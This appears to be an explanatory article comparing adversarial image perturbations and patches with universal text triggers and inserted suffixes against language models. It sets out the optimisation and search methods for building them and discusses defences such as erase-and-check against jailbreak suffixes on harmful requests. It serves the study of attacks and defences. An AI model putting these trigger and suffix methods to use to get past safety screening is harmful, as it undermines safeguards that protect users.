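# Adversarial patches and universal perturbations compared with text inserted to fool language models

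## Adversarial examples, patches, universal perturbations and text triggers

Universal perturbations, adversarial patches and text triggers are attacks on machine-learning models. In each, the attacker prepares one fixed alteration in advance and reuses it on almost any input to make the model produce a wrong or unwanted output. A universal perturbation is a faint pattern added to a whole image. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern confined to one region, such as a printed sticker placed somewhere in a scene. A text trigger is a short string of words or characters inserted into a text. Researchers described the two image attacks in 2016 and 2017. The text trigger followed in 2019 as a deliberate adaptation to language, which raises the question of how much of the research on images applies to text.

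### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns a label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of the early experiments on image attacks, has 1,000 such labels. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network assigns a probability to every label and returns the most probable one.

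The loss is a number that measures a network's error. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the calculation, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. To train a network, engineers compute the gradient with respect to the parameters, adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times.

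An attacker can run the same machinery on the input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of university lecture notes, write the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker leaves the parameters $\theta$ alone, takes an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

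$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Their example is a photograph of a pig that a network labels "airliner" after the attacker adds noise too faint to see. The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong output counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output and minimises the loss for it instead.

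### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change also fooled a second network trained on different data. The basic idea is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and cites two 2004 papers that demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters.

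*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for why a change too small to see can have a large effect on a network. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input number by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of inputs even though each shift stays the same size, and an image has many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. In their demonstration, a shift of one step on the 8-bit scale used for digital images was enough to change a network's answer.

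Without some limit the attacker could simply swap the pig for a picture of an airliner, so researchers usually cap the size of $\delta$. They measure it with a norm:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a cap on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, but each only slightly.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

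Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the change to the input has to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. Mądry and colleagues require only that an attacker has crafted the input to make the model misbehave in a pre-specified way. This section uses the broader sense because a bright sticker and a string of nonsense words are easy to notice. Here, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output.

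A description of an attack must also state what the attacker knows, which together with the permitted changes makes up the threat model. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Access to the parameters matters most here because it lets the attacker compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may include probabilities or only a final label. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters.

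White-box methods can also help attack a black-box model, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they work on models other than the one they were made on. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and then try them on the real target.

### One pattern for every picture, and one sticker for every scene

The attacks of 2013 and 2014 required a new calculation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single pattern $v$ could fool a classifier on nearly all natural images. They required that the norm of $v$ stay below a chosen limit and that adding $v$ to a randomly drawn image change the classifier's label with high probability.

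Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns for every network they tried. In their L-infinity experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 10, on a scale where the brightest value in an average image is about 250. Under that limit, one "quasi-imperceptible" pattern, as they describe it, changed the answers of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on 93.3% of the test images. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) call a limit of 10/255 a popular choice when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack in these experiments is untargeted, so any change of label counts as a success. Other researchers later built universal perturbations that push most images towards one label of the attacker's choice.

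A year after the first universal perturbations, *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Brown and colleagues replaced part of the image with a patch whose pixels could take any values. To make the patch work anywhere, they optimised it over many images while moving, scaling and rotating it at random. In their best-known demonstration, they photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker of the patch to the table, the classifier labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

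Brown and colleagues let their patch be visible because many systems process images without a person checking each one, so an attacker may not need to hide it. Even a person who notices the sticker may take it for a piece of art. A patch also suits the physical world better than a whole-image pattern, since anyone who can reach the table can put down a sticker, while adding a faint pattern to every pixel normally requires access to the image file.

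A universal perturbation makes small changes across the whole image, whereas an adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount within a limited area. Readers new to the subject often confuse the two attacks because both are universal and both cause image classifiers to fail. Brown and colleagues drew this contrast, noting that earlier universal perturbations had required a change to every pixel and that a defence designed for small changes may fail against a large local one.

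### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A neural network computes with numbers, so software must first convert text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and tokens with similar uses tend to have nearby vectors. From these vectors, a text classifier computes a label such as "positive review", while a generative language model computes probabilities for the next token and produces text by repeating that step.

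Most current language models combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes weights over the tokens in the text; in models that generate text, the weights usually cover only that token and the ones before it. The layer then updates the token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. An inserted token can therefore affect distant tokens. The weights add up to one, so any weight on an inserted token leaves less for the rest of the text. Most of the classifiers in the first trigger experiments were recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens in sequence and carries a running summary forward.

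Image attacks can't be applied directly to text because words are discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel value by one step and still have a picture, but can't add a small amount to a word. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* that the gradient with respect to a word does not exist, though the gradient with respect to its embedding does, because embeddings lie in a continuous space. However, following that gradient generally produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

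*Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) describes an early attempt to apply universal perturbations to text. The attacker adds the same vector, with a cap on its norm, to the embedding of every token. This closely follows the original method for images, but someone who can only type text into a system cannot carry it out, because typed text cannot produce the shifted vectors. An attack through ordinary text has to use real tokens, and the simplest way to do that is to insert some into the input.

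### Inserted text: from distractor sentences to triggers

Insertion attacks on text were not copied from computer vision. A few months before the adversarial patch appeared, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. One model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a final sentence to the paragraph about the jersey number a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore in an invented "Champ Bowl", and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, similar sentences cut the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 75% to 36%.

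Jia and Liang contrasted their attack with the attacks on image classifiers. A classifier that mislabels the pig after noise is added is oversensitive, since it responds to a change that doesn't affect what the image shows. A reading-comprehension model that is fooled by the sentence about Jeff Dean is, in their word, overstable, because it treats two sentences with different meanings as equivalent when they share words. Their main distractors were also not universal, since each took its wording from a particular question.

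In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for universal triggers, which are token sequences that cause a chosen output when added to the start or end of any input from a dataset. The search needed white-box access to one model, but the triggers often transferred to others. For a classifier of film reviews, they found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. With the trigger, the classifier labelled a review that called a film "thoroughly delightful" as negative.

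Wallace and colleagues explicitly linked triggers to earlier work on images. Triggers, they wrote, "are a new form of universal adversarial perturbation", adapted to discrete text, and they cited the 2016 work of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues as the original. To explain why universality makes an attack more dangerous, they also cited the patch paper by Brown and colleagues, whose argument theirs closely follows. An attacker needs access to the model only while preparing the attack. People with no access or expertise can then use the result by printing the patch as a sticker or pasting in the few words of the trigger.

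The other universal attack on text from the same period, by Behjati and colleagues, is linked even more directly to images, because two of its inventors, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, had also worked on the 2016 perturbations. The attack inserted words at the start of news stories that a classifier had to sort into four categories. A single word, "abandonware", cut the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 50%. NIST has since adopted the term "universal adversarial triggers" in its list of attacks on generative models, where the attacker looks for a prefix or suffix that makes the model comply with a request whatever the rest of the request contains.

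A trigger is universal, like both image attacks, but it otherwise has more in common with the patch, so "universal perturbation" is a slightly misleading name for it. The attacker confines the change to a few tokens and leaves the rest of the input as it was. No norm restricts how strange those tokens may be. The main limit is on their number, just as a patch is limited by its area. Wallace and colleagues observed that longer triggers work better, while shorter ones are stealthier.

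Triggers are also usually as easy to spot as patches. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, noted that earlier triggers were often ungrammatical and stood out from natural text, so they set out to generate ones that read more like ordinary English phrases. Brown and colleagues had similarly disguised their patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, which kept much of its effect. Most patches and triggers are conspicuous because the basic attack doesn't optimize for concealment, but an attacker can add that as a constraint.

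## What each attacker may change, and whether the right answer survives

To test a model against an attack, researchers must decide which altered inputs the attacker may produce and how the model should answer each one. A faint image perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged because people can't see the difference. Patches and inserted text may change the right answer, since a patch can cover the object the model should name and one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

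### The attack sets as formulas

A universal perturbation turns an image $x$ into

$$x' = x + v, \qquad \lVert v \rVert \le \xi$$

The attacker adds the pattern $v$ to the image, pixel by pixel, and keeps the norm of $v$ at or below a limit $\xi$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran experiments with an L-infinity limit and others with an L2 limit of 2,000. The average image in their test set has an L2 norm of about 50,000, so under the L2 limit the pattern's norm could be at most about 4% of the average image's. One such pattern changed the answers of the classifier ResNet-152 on 88.5% of the test images.

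An adversarial patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

$p$ holds the pixel values of the patch, and $m$ is a mask, a grid the same shape as the image with 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The first term sets the image to zero under the patch, and the second adds the patch there. If four neighbouring pixels have the values 10, 200, 30 and 90, and a patch with the values 255 and 0 covers the middle two, the result is 10, 255, 0, 90.

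*Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines patched images this way. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which describes a defence against patches, allows the attacker to choose any pixel values inside the region and put the region anywhere on the image. In its main experiments, the region is one square of limited size.

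Liu and colleagues also shorten the patched image to $x + \delta$, which hides a difference between a patch and a universal perturbation. A universal perturbation adds the same amounts to every picture, while a patch sets its pixels to the same values in every picture, so the amounts it adds depend on the original pixels. To turn a pixel white (255), for example, a patch adds 245 to a pixel of 10 but only 55 to a pixel of 200.

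For text, let $P$ be the original sequence of tokens, cut into two pieces $P_1$ and $P_2$. An insertion attack produces

$$P' = P_1 + \alpha + P_2$$

The plus sign here means joining sequences end to end, so the attacker places a sequence $\alpha$ between the two pieces. The limit is on the number of tokens in $\alpha$. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, distinguish three versions of the attack:

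- **Suffix:** the attacker adds one block at the end, giving $P + \alpha$. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, which follow the paragraph, have this form.
- **Contiguous insertion:** the attacker adds one unbroken block anywhere, giving $P_1 + \alpha + P_2$. A trigger at the front of a film review is the case in which $P_1$ is empty.
- **Scattered insertion:** the attacker adds single tokens $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ wherever they like, giving $P_1 + \tau_1 + P_2 + \dots + \tau_m + P_{m+1}$. "The film was good" might become "the zoning film was tapping good".

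A suffix is one kind of contiguous insertion, which is one kind of scattered insertion, so a guarantee against scattered insertion would cover all three. That guarantee is the hardest to provide, and it may be more than defenders need, since Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens.

### Overwriting and adding

A patch erases the pixels it covers. If it changes a row from 10, 200, 30, 90 to 10, 255, 0, 90, the original middle values can't be recovered from the new row. Even a defender who knows exactly where the patch is can only blank it out or guess what was underneath. The model must then rely on the rest of the picture, which is often sufficient. Xiang and colleagues point out that a dog in a photograph is still recognisable with one or two masks over it.

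An insertion leaves all of the original text in order, so a defender who deletes exactly the inserted tokens recovers $P$. The defender doesn't know which tokens were inserted, so erase-and-check, the defence that Kumar and colleagues propose, tries many deletions.

An insertion that leaves every original character alone may still change how much of the original text the model sees, or how that text is split into tokens. Many systems cut off texts beyond a maximum length, so a long insertion can push the end of the original out of view. The software also splits the text into tokens after the insertion, so some of the original tokens may change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a single extra space between a prompt and an added suffix can change the split considerably.

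Insertions also lengthen the text and shift everything after them. Adding one word to "the film was good" gives "zoning the film was good", which has a different word in each of the first four positions and an extra word in the fifth. A position-by-position comparison therefore counts the whole sentence as changed. Chen and colleagues prove guarantees based on this kind of count, the number of replaced tokens in a text of fixed length, and they state that the guarantees do not cover insertions or deletions. Patches avoid this problem because a patched image has the same number of pixels as before, and every pixel outside the patch stays where it was.

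Some image attacks add to a picture without changing any of its pixels. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) put a thin coloured border around the picture. Their imagined attacker wants to get a forbidden video past a website's filter without spoiling it for viewers. Each border is designed to work on any picture. A one-pixel border cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.13% to 10.53%, and a two-pixel border cut it to 0.44%. Plain black borders of the same widths left accuracy at about 73%.

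Żołna and colleagues also painted the border over the outermost pixels of the picture instead of outside them. Accuracy fell to 43.78% at a width of one pixel and to 0.12% at a width of four. At four pixels, the attack almost always succeeds whether or not the border covers any of the picture, which suggests that the added pattern causes the errors and that losing the covered pixels matters little. In this respect the border is the closest image counterpart to inserted text, but it is easier to undo because anyone who suspects a border can crop the edges, while inserted tokens can be anywhere in the text.

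### How many alterations there are

The sizes of these sets determine what a defender can feasibly check by brute force. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. A square patch of 32 by 32 covers 1,024 of them, or about 2%. Its top left corner can be in any of 193 columns and 193 rows, which gives 37,249 positions. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so the patch holds 3,072 values and has $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, possible contents.

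For text, if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a sequence of 20 tokens has $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible contents. Vocabulary sizes vary, and Chen and colleagues use 50,257 in some of their calculations. A text of 30 tokens has 31 places for an insertion, counting the start and the end.

| Alteration | Possible places | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 10 | 1 | about $10^{199{,}000}$ |
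| Patch of 32 × 32 pixels | 37,249 | about $10^{7398}$ |
| Block of 20 tokens in a 30-token text | 31 | about $10^{90}$ |
| One token in a 30-token text | 31 | 32,000 |

Multiplying the figures in the last row gives 992,000 cases. A classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second would check them all in under 17 minutes, so a defender can prove, by checking every case, that no single inserted token changes the answer for this text. With two adjacent tokens there are about 32 billion cases, which would take the same classifier about a year. This method is impractical for any patch of useful size, because even a single pixel has almost 17 million possible colours.

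An attack with more possible changes isn't necessarily more harmful. Universal perturbations are by far the most numerous in the table, but all of them leave the picture looking almost the same. The number of places in the table matters more to defenders, because nobody can try every possible patch, but a computer can blank out each of 37,249 regions in turn. A text has far fewer places to try.

### Patches beside the object and patches on top of it

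In the toaster demonstration the banana stays in full view, so "banana" remains a correct answer. It is less clear that "toaster" is a wrong one. ImageNet classifiers must give a single label even when a photograph shows several things, and Brown and colleagues believe that their patch exploits this. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) adds that Brown and colleagues' patches look somewhat like the object they imitate, so a sceptic could argue that the classifier has merely reported a picture of a toaster lying on the table.

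The control experiment by Brown and colleagues answers most of this objection. They pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into the same kinds of scenes, at the same range of sizes, and it was much less effective than the patch. If the classifier were only labelling what was in the scene, the toaster picture should have been at least as effective.

Karmon and colleagues did more to keep the right answer unchanged. They wanted patches that covered about 2% of the image and no part of the main object, so in most tests they placed the patch in or near a corner, where it was least likely to cover anything important. With ordinary pixel values, patches in the bottom right corner of new photographs produced the attackers' chosen label in 74.1% of cases. *Sparse-RS* (2020) makes the same argument for attacks confined to a frame along the edge of the image, which change 3% to 5% of the pixels without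 covering features of the correct class.

The patch formula doesn't guarantee that the right answer survives. If a bird takes up 30 by 30 pixels of a photograph, a patch of 32 by 32 can hide it completely. Under the definition that Xiang and colleagues use, the attack succeeds if the model then answers anything other than "bird", even though a person couldn't identify the bird either. A defended model that still answers correctly must be relying on the background, such as the branches and the sky. Photographs with small objects therefore limit, in practice, how well any defence can do against a patch that may go anywhere.

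How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the model is still wrong to answer "toaster" even if the patch covers the bird. In an untargeted attack, a plain grey square over the bird might be enough to change the model's answer, and we would learn little about the model from that.

### Keeping distractor sentences harmless

An insertion hides none of the original text, but it can change the meaning. Adding the single token "not" turns "the film was good" into "the film was not good", and it can do the same to a 30-token film review. The 992,000 cases counted above include "not" in every possible position, so a sentiment classifier that gave the same answer for all of them would probably be wrong about some. Researchers who attack text models therefore have to show that their insertions don't change the right answer.

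Jia and Liang set out the problem clearly in 2017. An altered example is valid, in their terms, only if a person would still give the original answer. They considered paraphrasing the paragraph, which would be the direct equivalent of adding invisible noise to an image, and rejected it because most edits to a sentence do change its meaning. Their solution was to add a sentence that deliberately has a different meaning from the one that answers the question. They built these sentences in four steps:

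1. A program alters the question so that no truthful reply to it can answer the original. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this example the fake answer is "Central Park".
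3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar of the statement, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

The attack then tries every surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that worsens its answer the most. If no sentence survives, it leaves the example unchanged. Jia and Liang put the sentence at the end of the paragraph because a sentence inserted in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and one inserted at the beginning would displace the topic sentence.

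To check the result, they read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and barely changed the meaning. They also gave the altered paragraphs to people. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the attack picks the worst result from up to five versions of each example, and somebody is likely to slip on one of five attempts even when nothing has changed. With one randomly chosen sentence per example, human F1 fell only to 89.2, while the sixteen models' average fell from 75 to about 47. When models failed on the main attack, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in 27.3% of their failures, so most human errors had nothing to do with the added sentence.

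A second attack in the same work used ten words of gibberish and was even more effective, cutting the average F1 of four models to 6.7. Jia and Liang took no steps to stop the gibberish from contradicting the real answer, but they found no contradiction in 100 examples, since a string of words with no meaning can't contradict anything. Fluent text is harder to notice than gibberish, but it is more likely to change what the input says and therefore the right answer.

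### Why sentiment words were off limits

A search for triggers can go wrong in a similar way. If an attacker wants a classifier to label negative film reviews as positive, the obvious word to insert is "amazing", but this may make the review itself more positive, in which case the classifier would be right to change its label. Wallace and colleagues called such triggers degenerate and used a published list of sentiment words to exclude them from the search. The best remaining three-word trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. It expresses no opinion of the film, although "comedy" may well be more common in favourable reviews.

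A list of sentiment words offers less protection on other tasks. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models for natural language inference, which read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of second sentences that had followed from the first, one model labelled 99.43% of them contradictions. But "nobody" is a negative word, and a person trying to make sense of the altered sentence might also see a contradiction. Another of their triggers, "sad", turns "people are outdoors" into "sad people are outdoors", which no longer follows from a first sentence that doesn't mention anyone's mood.

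Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect a change in the right answer. That can't explain the whole drop, since "championship" has no obvious meaning in front of most sentences, yet adding it reduced one model's accuracy on this class to 0.83%.

### When a suffix makes a harmful request harmless

The same question arises for systems that screen requests to a chatbot. Kumar and colleagues assume that a harmful request stays harmful whatever an attacker adds to it, up to a chosen number of tokens. If their defence flags the original request, it is guaranteed to flag the longer version too. Chen and colleagues object that twenty tokens are enough to make a harmful request safe, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Even four tokens might be enough, since a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this" could reasonably be classed as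 benign. Chen and colleagues conclude that a guarantee against very long suffixes is not desirable, because a screening system that meets it must ignore what the suffix means.

Kumar and colleagues have a good practical defence of their assumption. Someone who wants the instructions gains nothing from a suffix that truly withdraws the request. The dangerous suffix is one that leads the screening system to classify the request as withdrawn but doesn't stop the chatbot from answering it. Flagging requests with either kind of suffix does little harm if few honest users write them, but some of the guaranteed answers are then wrong when judged by meaning alone.

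Replacing tokens can change the right answer because it can remove meaning, just as a patch can hide a bird. Chen and colleagues define the smallest number of tokens whose information someone would have to remove before a request stopped being harmful. If the harm depends on an action and a target, the number is two. They judged the number themselves for 50 harmful requests, and the average was about three. Once an attacker has replaced those tokens, no system that follows the meaning of the text could still call the request harmful. Insertions have no equivalent limit, because they remove nothing and can change the meaning only by adding a condition, a negation or a new instruction.

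### Who decides what the right answer is

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by using the task's rules to determine the correct answer. *S1-Evo* (2026), which studies attacks that add misleading evidence to a decision-making model's input, checks whether the added text changes the correct answer under the task's original rules. Three language models judged 400 attacked examples and found that the correct answer stayed the same in 96.75% of them on average. This is reassuring, but the judges are also language models and might be misled by the same evidence.

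*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tries to preserve the right answer when the attack text is written. Its instructions for adding a sentence to a text forbid removing, changing or even correcting anything in the original, and require the addition to be superficial so that the main ideas don't change. Such instructions don't guarantee that the right answer stays the same, so it is still worth checking afterwards.

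Another way to determine the right answer is to ask who has authority over the input. A critic who adds "not" to their own review changes what it says, so its label should change too. If a stranger inserts the same word before the review reaches the classifier, the right label is arguably still the one for the critic's original, though no classifier could work that out from the altered text alone. A spammer has no authority to decide what counts as spam, so "this message is not spam" should have no effect on a filter. Similarly, when a chatbot reads a web page for a user, the page's writer has no authority over what the user asked for, so an instruction hidden in the page does not change the right response.

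The person who types a harmful request also types the suffix, and people are entitled to withdraw their own requests. Authority therefore doesn't so easily justify assuming that the longer text is still harmful. To treat it as harmful anyway, a screening system needs a separate rule, such as refusing any message that includes a harmful request, whatever else it contains.

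## Finding the attack: gradient descent on pixels and search over tokens

An attacker with full access to an image classifier can build a universal perturbation or a patch by making many small changes to pixel values, using the gradient to choose the direction of each change. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the usual search for a text trigger uses the gradient only to suggest replacement words, and then tries the most promising ones on the model.

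### Adding up pushes to make a universal perturbation

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assemble their pattern from small pushes, each of which carries one image across a boundary. They start with a pattern $v$ that is zero everywhere and a set of sample images, and take the images in turn:

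1. They add the current pattern to the image $x_i$. If this already changes the classifier's answer, they go on to the next image.
2. If the answer hasn't changed, they look for the smallest extra push that changes it. With $k(x)$ for the label the classifier gives to $x$, the push is

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad k(x_i + v + r) \neq k(x_i)$$

3. They add the push to the pattern. If the total is now over the size limit, they project it, which means replacing it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
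4. After the last image, they count how many of the sample images the pattern fools. If the share is below their target, they go through the images again.

Under an L-infinity limit of 10, projection cuts off the excess at each pixel. If the pattern already adds 8 to a pixel and the new update would add 5 more, projection reduces the total from 13 to 10. Under an L2 limit, projection shrinks the whole pattern by the same factor.

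The method may need several passes because a push that works for one image, or the projection, can spoil the pattern for an earlier image. It looks for a pattern that works within the limit, not the smallest one that works. Many such patterns exist. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample images, they got a different pattern each time, and the five they compared for one network were almost perpendicular to one another.

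They built their main patterns from 10,000 training images, about ten for each ImageNet label, and tested them on 50,000 other images. With an L-infinity limit of 10, the patterns changed six networks' answers on 77.8% to 93.7% of the test images. The rates were nearly the same on the images used to build the patterns, so the patterns weren't specific to those images. Even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per label, fooled the classifier GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Some of the networks' original answers were already wrong, so these rates aren't quite error rates.

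### Training a patch on random scenes

Brown and colleagues wanted a particular wrong answer, so they wrote the patch search as a single optimisation problem. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the image that results from pasting the patch $p$ into the image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. The best patch for a target label $\hat{y}$ is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

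The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random images, transformations and locations. The attacker can't compute this average exactly, but can approximate it well enough with random samples. At each step the attacker picks random images, pastes the patch into each at a random place, size and angle, and computes the gradient of the log-probability of "toaster" with respect to the patch's pixels. The attacker then changes those pixels slightly in the direction that raises the average log-probability, and repeats the step with new samples.

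The logarithm gives extra weight to scenes where the patch is failing. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 10% in one scene counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100% in another, so a patch can't score well by working in a few scenes and not at all in the rest. The random transformations prepare the patch for physical use, where someone who puts a sticker on a table can't control the angle or distance of the camera.

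Besides the banana demonstration, which covered only one scene, Brown and colleagues ran a systematic test. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 random test images and recorded how often the classifier labeled the image "toaster". With 400 images, each point on their graph has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points. Larger patches succeeded more often. The patches had to cover a much larger area than attacks designed for one image and one position, which can sometimes succeed by changing a single pixel.

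In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured the effect of patch size and position by pasting ready-made patches from a public collection into ImageNet photographs. One patch, designed to make classifiers answer "plate", covered about 5% of the image. Placed at random, it changed 36% to 57% of correct answers, depending on which of five classifiers was attacked. At a quarter of that area, the range was 11% to 35%. These figures count any wrong answer, which is easier to cause than a specific one such as "toaster".

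Choosing where to put a patch is a discrete problem, like choosing a word, but an attacker can solve it by trying every position on a grid. Kimhi and colleagues did this for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. With the larger patches, at least one position changed the classifier's answer for 84% of images with the "plate" patch and 94% with an "electric guitar" patch. Some of those positions put the patch over the main object, so part of the increase may come from hiding the object.

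### Choosing trigger words with a linear estimate

Wallace and colleagues built their trigger search on HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. To make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose the number of words in the trigger and start with "the" in every position.
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of positive reviews and compute the loss for the label "negative". Average the gradient over the batch for the embedding of each trigger word.
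3. For each position, use that gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if each word in the vocabulary replaced the current one.
4. Keep the words with the best estimates, for example 20 per position, and measure the real loss on the batch with each of them in place.
5. Work through the positions from left to right, carrying forward the few best sequences found so far, for example five. This is a beam search.
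6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

The batch average makes the trigger universal, just as the average over scenes does for the patch. The estimate in the third step is linear. If the current word has the embedding $e$ and a candidate has the embedding $e'$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} L$$

This multiplies each coordinate of $e' - e$ by the slope of the loss in that coordinate and sums the results. Scoring the entire vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once.

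Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one set of reviews and tested them on another. The three-word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 29.1%, while a one-word trigger reduced it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Several random starting points led to triggers with a similar loss, so a text classifier has many effective triggers, just as an image classifier has many universal perturbations. Beam search helped little or not at all against classifiers, but it helped considerably against reading-comprehension models. Measuring the real loss for more candidates in the fourth step improved the results much more than beam search did.

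### A vocabulary of three words

A toy example shows why the real loss matters. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The attacker's loss for a word with embedding $e$ is $(e-1)^2$, so the best word is the one at 1. The trigger currently contains the word at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient, $2(e-1)$, is −2.

| Replacement word | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Real loss |
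|---|---|---|---|
| Word at 1 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Word at 3 | 3 × (−2) = −6 | −5 | 4 |

The word at 3 has the lowest linear estimate of the loss, −5, but choosing it raises the actual loss from 1 to 4. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate however far the embedding moves, but the loss starts to rise again once the embedding passes 1. A loss of −5 is also impossible, because the loss is a square and can't be negative.

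A small continuous step has no such problem. Moving against the gradient by a tenth of its size takes the embedding from 0 to 0.2 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64. If the embedding were a pixel value, the attacker could keep this improvement and take another step. But no word has the embedding 0.2, and the nearest word is the one at 0, so an attacker who converts to a real word after every step returns to the start each time. Without those conversions, three more steps would bring the embedding to about 0.59, where the nearest word is the one at 1.

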